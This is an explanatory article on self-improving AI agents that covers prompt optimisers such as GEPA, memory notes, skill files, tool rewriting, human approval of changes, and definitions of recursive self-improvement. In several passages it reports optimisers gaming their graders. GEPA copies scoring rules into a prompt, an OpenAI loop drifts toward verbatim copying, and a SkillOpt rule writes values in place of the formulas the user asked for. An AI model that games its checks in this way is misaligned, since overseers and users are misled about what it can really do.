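# Self-improving AI systems in use today: prompt revision, training on filtered outputs, memory notes, and what they do not yet do

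## What can an AI system change about itself?

A self-improving AI system uses the results of its work to change itself in ways that affect its later work. Several kinds are in use in 2026. Some systems rewrite their instructions after failing a test, and some keep notes from one session to the next. Others produce answers that their developer filters and uses to train the next version. Nearly all of them are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. How ambitious a system is depends mostly on which of its parts can change and how much of the work people still do.

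### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool, reading the result and choosing again. A company might use one to approve business trips. When an employee asks to spend three nights in Lisbon, the agent looks up flights and hotels, compares the prices with the travel policy, and either approves the trip or passes it to a manager.

The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they determine the text it produces for a given input. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so approving the Lisbon trip, or ten thousand more trips, does not change them. If the developer trains the model further (fine-tuning), the result is a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the developer can test, release or later restore.

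The context, which is the text the model reads when it answers, does change from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in terms of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. For the travel agent, the context holds the employee's request, the hotel prices from the search, and the steps so far. It also holds the prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "approve trips under $2,000 if the hotel is below the cap for that city." The prompt is the same for every employee until a person or a program edits it.

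The model retains nothing between calls, so other software, called the harness, has to assemble the context each time, run the hotel search and return the results. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a guide from May 2026, counts everything around the model as harness, including instructions, tools, routing and validation checks. A validation check in the travel agent might block any approval that lacks a budget code, whatever the model writes. Memory is also part of the harness. The agent can write short memory notes to a file, and the harness then places them in the context of later sessions.

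*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which the paper calls the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts, Σ = (p, m, T, g), which are the prompt, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement replaces θ with a new θ′ or replaces some part of Σ. Weight updates tend to be slow and costly, and they affect the model's behaviour broadly. Harness updates are faster and easier to reverse.

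Suppose the travel agent keeps approving hotels that are too expensive because the search tool returns prices without city tax. An extra line in the prompt could fix this. So could a memory note with the same content, or a rewritten search tool that returns the full price. The developer could also collect a few thousand runs in which the agent handled the tax correctly and train the model on them. A developer can delete a bad line from a prompt in seconds, but removing an unwanted behavior from the weights may mean going back to an older checkpoint and losing the newer one's other improvements.

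### Propose, grade, keep

Most methods that automate such repairs follow the same loop. Something proposes a change, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the result, and the system keeps the change for later runs only if the score is good enough. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng et al., 2025) divides the cycle into four components: the inputs that define a task, the agent, an environment that returns feedback, and an "optimiser" that updates the agent before it runs again. The cycle stops when performance reaches a target or levels off.

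OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises about 70 sections of a technical document on a drug, starting from a very plain prompt. Four graders score its summaries. The first is a short program that checks whether chemical names in the section reappear in the summary, the second compares the summary's length with a target of 100 words, the third measures its similarity to the source text, and the fourth is another language model that scores it against written criteria. If the combined score is too low, a model writes a new prompt and the tests run again. This repeats until the score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, or the number of attempts reaches a limit, such as ten. A prompt that passes replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for the next round. If none passes, engineers get an alert to fix the prompt by hand.

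The loop improves whatever the graders measure, so their details matter a great deal. The length grader in this example gives full marks to any text of 80 to 120 words, even nonsense, which is a good reason to run it alongside the other three. Judging the result on the same cases that shaped it can also mislead. If a developer spends a week revising the travel prompt against the same fifty requests, the prompt may work well on those fifty and little else. Developers usually guard against this with a held-out set, which is a group of test cases used only to measure the result and never to revise the prompt.

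Earlier researchers had both stricter and looser standards for judging a program's changes to itself. Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected future reward. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules. Present systems mostly use a test score, which is far weaker than a proof but takes far less work than having a person read everything.

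### Changes that outlast the task

Agents often correct their mistakes without improving in any lasting way. For example, a hotel search might reject a date because the day and month are in the wrong order. The agent reads the error message, swaps them and retries successfully. But the retry changed only the context, which the harness discards when the task ends, so the next session can make the same mistake unless the correction is saved. Ren and colleagues treat such context as temporary state and exclude it from their definition of self-improvement. If the agent saves "this tool needs the day first" as a memory note, the correction becomes a lasting change.

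*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also requires that an update durably change how the agent acts. The update must come from the agent's own experience, and the system must have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own. Applied strictly, that last condition would exclude much current practice, so the survey sets no hard cut-off. It describes a range from "proto-evolution", such as revising a prompt in response to feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and reconfigures itself without help. The survey calls full autonomy an aspiration that is not yet the norm.

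### Five questions for any system

With a range that wide, the label "self-evolving" by itself says little about a product or an experiment. Five questions pin it down better:

1. What changes: the prompt, the notes, the tools and control code, or the weights?
2. Who or what proposes the change?
3. Who or what grades it?
4. Who approves it before it takes effect?
5. Does the next round start from the improved version?

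A grader returns a score, while approval is the decision to put a change into use. In OpenAI's summarising example, a passing score counts as approval, and a person steps in only when the attempts run out. The May 2026 guide separates the two steps. The loop starts from traces, which are complete records of single runs, including reasoning, tool calls and results (Anthropic also calls them "transcripts" or "trajectories"). People and models comment on the traces, software turns the comments into tests, and an analysis tool ranks the harness changes that seem most worthwhile. A coding agent can then implement them. Companies running the same software can differ in who approves these changes. OpenAI describes a common starting point in which a developer reviews the edited code before it goes in, but also allows for a version that merges and deploys changes automatically. OpenAI expects more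 automation as developers come to trust the tests.

It can also be unclear who proposes a change. Ren and colleagues point out that an agent may edit its own prompt or notes directly, or may only generate the examples from which a separate training procedure computes new weights. In the second case, the training procedure, which people usually choose, determines what effect those examples have.

The table gives typical answers for four methods. Individual systems vary, above all on approval.

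| Method | What changes | Who proposes | Who grades | Who approves | Does the next round start from the improved version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt revision | The standing instructions | A model that reads test results and feedback | A program, a person or another model | A developer, or a score threshold that a developer set | Yes, the winning prompt becomes the new baseline |
| Memory notes | Stored text that later sessions read | The agent, during or after a task | Often nobody before the note takes effect | Often nobody, note by note | Yes, in the sense that later sessions read the notes |
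| Filtered self-training | The weights, through fine-tuning | The model generates outputs; training code computes the change | Whatever filters the outputs: a program, a person or a model | The developer, who decides whether to release the checkpoint | Only if the new checkpoint generates the next batch |
| Direct weight editing (laboratory work) | The weights, through updates that the model helps to specify | The model, for example by writing its own training text | Tests that researchers run after the update | The researchers who set up the experiment | Depends on the experiment |

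A memory note can take effect without being tested. If an AI travel agent wrongly records that Lisbon has no city tax, it may process the next Lisbon request at the wrong price. Filtered self-training involves far more checks, so it takes longer.

In August 2025, Fang and colleagues wrote that most agent systems kept a fixed design once deployed. By July 2026, Ren and colleagues were describing self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

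### Two uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Taken literally, recursive self-improvement means that each improved AI system is better at producing the next improvement. The travel agent's prompt loop does not obviously qualify, even though every round starts from a better prompt. A better prompt makes the agent better at approving trips, but it does not make the model that revises the prompts any better at revising them. According to Ren and colleagues, the self-referential loop appears when the procedure that makes the improvements also improves.

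AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" in two other, very different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the phrase for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." In the same month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI meant that "AI development is itself accelerated by AI". On that broad reading, a model that writes code for the next model's training run already counts. In September, the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*, noted that leading companies define the term differently. It quoted John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, who said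 that developers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" in both senses. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes it in *An Alien Mind* as machine intelligence playing a growing part in its own development, which is a matter of degree. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes a Recursive Self-Improvement team whose systems are to speed up research and "ultimately conduct" it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes progress toward recursive self-improvement from "full" recursive self-improvement, which the company does not yet know how to reach safely. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity proposed the terms "weak" and "strong" recursion to distinguish different ideas.

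The five questions are also useful for reading announcements of "recursive self-improvement", which may not state who chose the goal or who approved the result. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A month later, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked across the industry in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* and found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

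## How does a system rewrite its own prompt from test results?

A prompt is ordinary text, so a language model can rewrite it and a program can test the new version without a training run. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier methods by what guides the rewriting. In 2023, OPRO gave a model its previous prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Promptbreeder, from the same year, kept a population of prompts, altered them and selected the high scorers for the next round. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of several model calls, made such searches available to ordinary developers. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), DSPy treats the wording of a prompt as a setting to tune, and its optimisers search for the wording that scores best on a measure the developer picks. One of these optimisers,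 MIPROv2, chooses instructions and worked examples together.

OPRO and MIPROv2 use test scores to guide their search for better prompts. A score can show that a prompt failed 12 out of 50 cases, but not why it failed them.

### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had a model read the traces of its runs and work out in words what went wrong before it touched the prompt. (The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.) The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of test cases, a grader and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the grading. GEPA divides the cases into two groups, feedback cases that it learns from and selection cases on which it compares prompts. Then it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

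1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a small batch of feedback cases and save the traces.
3. Grade each run. The grader returns a number and, where possible, a comment, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the criteria that the answer failed.
4. Show a model the prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments. It decides which instructions caused the failures and writes a revised prompt.
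5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score does not improve.
6. If the average does improve, score the new prompt on all the selection cases and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection cases. If a system has several prompts, such as one for planning and one for searching, GEPA edits them in turn, one per pass.

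One test used HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one document. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then writes a second query. The starting prompt for that query was a single-line instruction to write it from the question and the summary. GEPA's version is far longer, with instructions to look for whatever the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. In one of its examples, the first document has the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should name the region.

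The comments in step 3 seem to matter a great deal. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The grader checks separately whether each link works, whether the cited page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 when GEPA received separate comments on each of these checks, but fell by 0.021 when it received only one overall number. Each figure averages only two optimisation runs, so the sizes are rough.

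### Choosing which prompt to build on

In step 1, GEPA keeps a prompt eligible as a parent if it has the best score on at least one selection case. Agrawal and colleagues found that when the optimiser instead builds on the prompt with the best average score, it tends to make one improvement and then spend the rest of its budget failing to better it.

Suppose the pool holds four prompts and there are three selection cases:

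| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Mean | Eligible as a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | Yes, best on case 1 |
| B | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.57 | Yes, best on case 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.60 | Yes, best on case 3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | No |

D has a higher mean score than A or B, but C equals or beats it on every case, so we can probably learn little from D that we couldn't learn from C. A scores poorly overall but is far ahead on case 1. It may contain an instruction that the others lack, and a later revision could keep that instruction and fix the rest.

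GEPA then picks one of the eligible prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of cases it leads. Here A, B and C are equally likely to be picked. If another prompt tied A's 0.9 on case 1 but did worse on the other two cases, GEPA would also drop it, because A dominates it. If the budget ran out at this point, GEPA would return C, which has the best mean.

With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points over the starting prompt. Always building on the prompt with the best average score gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four prompts gained 5.1. An optional step that merges prompts from two separate lines of descent helped GPT-4.1 mini on average, but on one benchmark it pushed Qwen3 8B well below its starting score.

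### The margins over other methods

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. They used six benchmarks, covering questions that require information from several documents, fact-checking, instruction following, privacy and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score, Qwen3 8B | Mean score, GPT-4.1 mini |
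|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | Nothing | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | Weights | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and worked examples | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | Instructions | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 averages about 7 points on each model. The "over 10%" in the abstract applies to individual benchmarks.

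How many fewer rollouts GEPA needs than GRPO also depends on which rollouts are counted. GRPO used 24,000 per benchmark. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 in total, with an average of 3,936, or about a sixth as many. The better-known figure of "up to 35x fewer" counts only the rollouts until the best prompt appeared, which took 678 on one benchmark. Most of GEPA's rollouts are used to score candidate prompts against the selection cases. The learning itself took between 79 and 737.

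That is a large saving for a team that cannot train the model it rents. But the comparison with reinforcement learning used only one small model, so it is weak evidence that rewriting prompts beats training in general.

### Why the winning score is too high

Any method that tries many prompts and keeps the top scorer will overstate its gain, because the top score is partly luck. Imagine 20 prompts that are all equally good, each truly passing 70% of cases, and a test of 50 cases. A typical prompt passes 35. Chance spreads the results, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The luckiest of 20 independent results lands, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

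70% + 1.87 × 6.5% ≈ 82%

So the top-scoring prompt appears to have gained 12 points, though it is no better than the other 19 and would pass about 70% of fresh cases. If the system tried 100 prompts, the best score would be about 86%. With 20 prompts and a test of 500 cases, it would be about 74%. In practice, the inflation is often somewhat smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same cases and tend to fail the same hard ones.

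The held-out set therefore has to be a third group of cases, separate from the selection cases, and it must not be used to make later choices. If a team checks the held-out score after every optimisation run and ships whichever prompt scored best, the held-out set becomes another selection set.

Lumer and colleagues measured the gap between gains on selection cases and gains on held-out cases. They gave GEPA 24 feedback cases and 24 selection cases, and held out 500 more on topics that appeared in neither set. In the first run, the winning prompt gained 0.202 on the selection cases and 0.079 on the held-out cases (from 0.702 to 0.781). Two repeats of the whole optimisation produced held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement is real, but the first run's selection gain was more than double its held-out gain.

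Nearly half the words in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt were training questions and answers that the optimising model had copied in. To test whether this explained the inflated score, they ran the prompt on the 24 exact questions it could have memorised. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics, so the copied answers made the prompt longer without measurably improving it. They attribute the inflated score mainly to choosing among prompts on a small sample with a noisy grader.

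The gap between selection and held-out scores can be larger. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a simple prompt search on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions. The search tried 20 prompts on 30 selection cases, and the winner scored 96.7% on those cases but 51.5% on the held-out test. Luck among 20 prompts cannot alone explain a 45-point drop, so the selection cases were probably also easier than the test. Extra searching can also lower the held-out score, as it did on a mathematics benchmark where tripling the number of rollouts raised the selection score.

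### Versions that companies offer

Microsoft sells this kind of loop as Agent Optimizer, a public preview within Foundry, its service for building agents. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* uses an agent that approves business trips to illustrate the problem. The agent approves a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's sign-off because it never called the tool that checks the budget. An engineer adds a rule about costs, and the agent starts escalating emergency trips that it used to approve. Rewording the rule fixes the handling of emergency trips but breaks two other scenarios.

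Agent Optimizer searches for a version that does well on all the test cases together. A separate model, the reflector, analyzes the traces of failed runs to look for the cause, and can propose changes to the prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill files or the choice of model. The system scores every candidate with the same graders on the same data. In Microsoft's illustration, the winning prompt contains an explicit cost threshold and escalation rules, and the expensive trip now goes to a vice-president.

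Microsoft found that the quality of the reflector mattered more than anything else it could change, including the model that runs the agent. Its post does not name the reflector or give figures for this finding, but it is consistent with the result from Lumer and colleagues, in which an optimiser without detailed comments made the agent worse. Prompt revision is often not purely self-improvement, because most methods, according to Liang and colleagues, rely on a more capable outside model to rewrite a weaker model's prompt. Lumer and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.5 to revise the prompts of an agent that ran on GPT-5.4. A more capable model is not strictly necessary, since Agrawal and colleagues had Qwen3 8B successfully revise its own prompt.

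Microsoft also reports that the reflector sometimes proposes a fix that passes every test but makes the agent worse on inputs the tests do not cover, and gives this as its reason for requiring a developer to approve each change. The developer sees what changed and why, and can reject it. An approved version can be rolled back later. A person reading a new prompt may notice that a rule is too broad, but cannot try it on thousands of requests. Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt improved 287 of the 500 held-out tasks and worsened 147, and a reviewer probably could not have predicted which. Microsoft is building a way to send only part of the live traffic to a new version first.

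OpenAI's drug-document summariser, described earlier, has no such approval step. A summary needs 0.8 to pass the chemical-name grader and 0.85 to pass each of the graders for length, similarity to the source and the model's judgement. A prompt passes if its summary passes three of the four graders or averages at least 0.85. OpenAI's published code allows only three attempts per section.

The sample run shows how such rules can go wrong. The system revised the prompt five times over five sections, and the final version forbids the summariser to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" or leave anything out, which amounts to telling it to copy. Three of the four graders reward copying, and a prompt can be accepted even if it fails the fourth, which checks length. On the last section the four scores added up to exactly 3.000, the total that a word-for-word copy of a long section would get, with full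 marks from three graders and zero for length. OpenAI's fixed instructions to the rewriting model contributed too, since they also called for prompts that forbid paraphrase. OpenAI presents the code as a simplified example, advises keeping old versions to fall back on, and recommends that a person approve new prompts in real use.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has moved furthest towards testing on live users. It launched a preview of its optimisation tools on 30 April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview*, 2026) and made the main tools generally available on 17 June (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents*, 2026). The service reads production traces and grader results and recommends changes to prompts and tool descriptions, each with a reason tied to failures it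 observed. The customer can test a recommendation on a fixed dataset and then run an A/B test, which sends some real requests to the old version and some to the new one and compares the outcomes. According to the product's documentation, AWS's *AgentCore optimization*, each configuration is a numbered snapshot that nobody can alter, so the customer can always tell which version produced which result.

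An A/B test serves much the same purpose as a held-out set, because the optimiser has had no access to the requests. It also includes kinds of request that the test designers did not think of. However, some real users get the worse version while the test runs.

### Plain baselines and new models

Chen reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks and found average improvements of about 11 points on both GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B, close to the original results. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the diagnosis and the choice of parent prompts, and how much from trying many prompts and keeping a good one.

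Chen's comparison method shows a model a few random examples of the task, asks for a prompt, scores the result and keeps the best so far. It reads no traces and revises nothing. On GPT-4.1 mini it tied with GEPA at an average score of 61.14, using 55% fewer rollouts and costing 32% less. GEPA was ahead on HotpotQA, by 65 to 59, and on one of the mathematics sets. Chen's method was ahead on instruction following, fact-checking and privacy. Its prompts were also much shorter, about a quarter of the length of GEPA's on the privacy benchmark. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the exact tie means little, but it still suggests trying the cheaper method first. Diagnosis seems to be worth its extra cost mainly on tasks with several steps of reasoning, where it is hard to tell from a wrong final answer which step failed.

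Lumer and colleagues tested whether a person could skip the search. They took GEPA's best prompt, removed the memorised answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 tasks, this version achieved 57% of the full gain, but the gain was too small to rule out chance. They call it a hand-written baseline, but its rules came from GEPA's prompt. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) provides a better test of hand-written prompts. GEPA's prompts did very well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they were tuned for, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6, human-written prompts beat them on both benchmarks, algebra and graduate-level science.

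An optimised prompt may not help models other than the one it was tuned on. Agrawal and colleagues did find that gains carried over. Prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, against 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Later studies are less encouraging. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between models in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven others worse. In *APO-DD* (2026), a study of separating the threads of a group chat, some prompts tuned on one model did worse than the starting prompt on another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) links such failures to particular combinations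 of edit and task, which would make them at least partly predictable.

Companies change models often, so a prompt that took thousands of test runs to find may need another search after the next upgrade. A team that does not rerun its tests may never notice that the old prompt makes the new model perform worse.

Gains can also fail to carry over to a broader version of the same task. Lesort and colleagues had three of the models that had improved at puzzles play against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten standard openings. The average quality of their moves did not improve significantly. Similarly, a company's agent could improve on a test set of refund requests without improving at customer service in general.

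### When it pays

Prompt revision works best on tasks the model is able to do but the current prompt fails to bring out. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) distinguish three reasons for a low score: the model may lack the knowledge, run out of room to answer, or misread the instructions or use the wrong format. They found that a better prompt fixes only the last. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every optimiser they tried scored at the bottom of the scale. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt.

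Formatting errors can make a model look much less able than it is. *ESPO* (2026) describes a newer optimiser that groups errors by cause before proposing edits. In the paper, a Qwen3 model with a deliberately weak starting prompt scored 15% on school-level arithmetic problems. GEPA raised the score to 35.4% and ESPO raised it to 91.4%. The model could already do the arithmetic, but its answers did not match the expected output format. The large gain is therefore slightly misleading, since an engineer who read ten of the failed answers might have found the same problem.

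Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so there is less to fix. Yang and Li found no significant gain from any of four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model that already solved all 60 problems in one of their mathematics tests. Several of their other tests had only 20 held-out cases, too few to rule out modest improvements. But a model's strength alone does not determine how much it gains. In the chess study, four of eight models improved significantly with at least one of six optimisers. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a mid-ranked model, gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. No optimiser raised the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, and one lowered it by more than eight points.

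Yang and Li report one clear success on a strong model. GEPA improved gpt-6's score on a financial analysis task by 0.14, although the two scores they print for the comparison, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.187. They attribute about a quarter of the gain to reward hacking. GEPA had inferred some of the scoring rules from the grader's comments and written them into the prompt, including a warning that violations score zero. An optimiser needs detailed comments to diagnose failures, but it will also use them to tailor the prompt to the grader.

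The method works better on narrow tasks than on broad ones. *p1* (2026) found that on a mixed collection of reasoning problems, GEPA's prompts left performance close to that of the unoptimised model and tended towards memorisation. One prompt has to serve every case, and advice that helps with geometry may be useless or distracting for probability.

The search costs little compared with model training. Chen's GEPA runs cost about $11 per benchmark, and the chess study cost around $800 for 141 optimisation runs. Longer prompts then add to the cost of every request. In a small sample, Lumer and colleagues' agent used about 32% more tokens per query after optimisation, partly because it looked up more material.

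The simplest precaution is to retest the old prompt alongside the new one. Yang and Li scored both on the same day because the same prompt's score on the same model could drift by 0.028 from one day to the next. GEPA's measured gain on qwen3.8-flash for the financial task was 0.0024, so a team that tested the two prompts on different days could easily have reported a gain ten times that size, or a loss.

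## Can an agent improve its own tools, skills and code?

A model can rewrite other parts of a harness besides the prompt. Tool descriptions, stored procedures and the harness's source code are also text, so the same loop of proposing, testing and keeping edits works on them. Editing the code can change far more about the agent than adding a line to the prompt can, but it can stop the agent from working.

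### Rewriting tools after failed runs

A model's only information about a tool is its name, description, input labels and output. If the travel agent's booking tool has an input labelled "user", the model might enter "Maria" where the software requires an account number. Relabelling the input "user_id" would probably prevent the mistake.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, recommends that change and explains how engineers there use Claude to find others. They write realistic tasks with checkable answers, run an agent on them, and paste the traces into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude looks for places where the agent got stuck and rewrites the tools, often many at once so that their descriptions stay consistent. When Anthropic launched web search, for example, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. A better tool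 description steered it away from this.

Other fixes change what a tool returns. An agent can act on an error message that shows a correctly formatted date, but not on a bare error code. Replacing long random identifiers with readable names made Claude more accurate at retrieval. Letting the agent request a short reply cut one Slack result from 206 tokens to 72, which leaves more room in the context.

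Anthropic tried the process on its internal Slack and Asana tools and measured the results on held-out tasks. The optimised tools did better than expert versions, whether researchers had written those by hand or Claude had written them. The improvement over Claude's own versions suggests that the gain came from reading the failures, not just from Claude's skill at writing descriptions. Anthropic used its own tools and tasks, so other companies may see different results.

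In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), engineers gave an agent a flawed tool. The agent tried it dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to help later agents avoid the problems it had found. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A decent tool would presumably gain less, since it has fewer problems to fix.

### Skill files

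A skill file is a stored procedure for a kind of task. The travel agent might have one for trips with several stops that lists the steps for pricing each leg, adding city taxes and checking the total against the cap. The harness loads the file when it is relevant to the task, so the agent can have many procedures without reading them all for every task. Anthropic described its version, Agent Skills, in October 2025.

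Kargwal's *Self-improving agents* gives an earlier example, Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft and kept a growing library of skills as executable code. Many newer skill files are written mainly in prose, which a person can check and a different model can follow.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits a skill file using some methods from model training. The model that does the tasks stays frozen. A second model, the optimiser, reads a batch of traces, 40 by default, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. SkillOpt applies only the proposals that the optimiser ranks highest, normally two to four, because a complete rewrite can erase rules that were working. It then tests the edited skill on a separate selection set and keeps the edit only if the score rises. The optimiser also gets a list of rejected edits so that it does not keep proposing them. Final scores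 come from a third set of tasks that is not used to choose edits.

These are the test scores for GPT-5.5 without a tool-using harness:

| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written skill | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (general questions) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
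| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Mean | 58.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tried. Its headline gain of 23.5 points for GPT-5.5 is measured against using no skill. A human-written skill alone raises the score by about 15 points. SkillOpt adds 8.6 more on average, and over half of that comes from the mathematics benchmark.

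Even the scores in the SkillOpt column may be a little too high. On the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used to compare settings, the default settings scored 87.1 (SearchQA), 77.5 (SpreadsheetBench) and 61.3 (LiveMathematicianBench). The scores in the table equal the best results from varying the number of edits allowed per step and how that number shrinks over time. If Yang and colleagues chose the settings by those scores, some of the difference between the table's scores and the default scores is luck.

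The finished skills are short, from 379 to 1,995 tokens, and contain one to four accepted edits. Most of the rules look like sensible habits, such as inspecting a workbook's structure before changing it. One spreadsheet rule has the agent write computed values into cells even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads the values. This rule raises the score, but someone who asked for a formula probably wanted one that updates.

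GPT-5.5 optimised its own skills in these runs, so they count as self-improvement in a fairly strict sense. Weaker models can also improve their own skills, but less effectively. GPT-5.4-nano gained 11.9 points on spreadsheets when it edited its own skill and 19.0 when GPT-5.5 did the editing. The skills also worked outside the setting that produced them, to varying degrees. A spreadsheet skill learned in OpenAI's Codex harness raised GPT-5.5's score from 22.1 to 81.8 in Claude Code, but a mathematics skill transferred the same way added only 1.6 points.

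### Longer tasks and a better starting point

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, found much smaller gains. They ran SkillOpt, GEPA and a third optimiser, SkillAdam, on long tasks that involved repairing computer systems from a command line, serving simulated customers and running business workflows. Every run started from the same hand-written skill, a general instruction to make a fresh, complete check before declaring a task finished. With the sixteen skills that the optimisers produced, the agent succeeded on average only 0.1 points more often than with the starting skill, and it read about 16% more input tokens.

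The results behind the average vary by model and task. With GPT-6-Luna, all three optimisers gained between 4 and 6.5 points on business workflows and lost at least 4 points on customer service. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SkillOpt's skill scored 11 points below the starting skill on the command-line tasks. But that test has only 18 tasks, each run three times, so 11 points is a difference of six more failures in 54 attempts.

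All the optimisers had shown progress on their selection tasks. To see how much of it could be luck, Zhou and colleagues simulated each optimiser's acceptance rule on candidates identical to the starting skill. With 30 selection tasks or fewer, these unchanged copies appeared to improve by about as much as the optimisers' real candidates.

The extra tokens have a simple cause. An agent usually re-sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If the fixed instructions take F tokens and each turn adds h tokens to the conversation, a task of R turns reads a total of

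X = RF + h × R(R − 1)/2

If an agent has 10,000 tokens of instructions, adds 2,000 tokens per turn, and rereads everything each turn, it reads 580,000 tokens in a 20-turn task and 792,000 in a 24-turn task, so 20% more turns means 37% more reading. The optimisers' edits kept adding turns. Of 97 scored edits, 91 made the skill longer. About half of the new rules were instructions to check work again, and none were instructions to read less. Zhou and colleagues suggest penalising each edit for the turns it adds and letting the optimiser merge or delete old rules.

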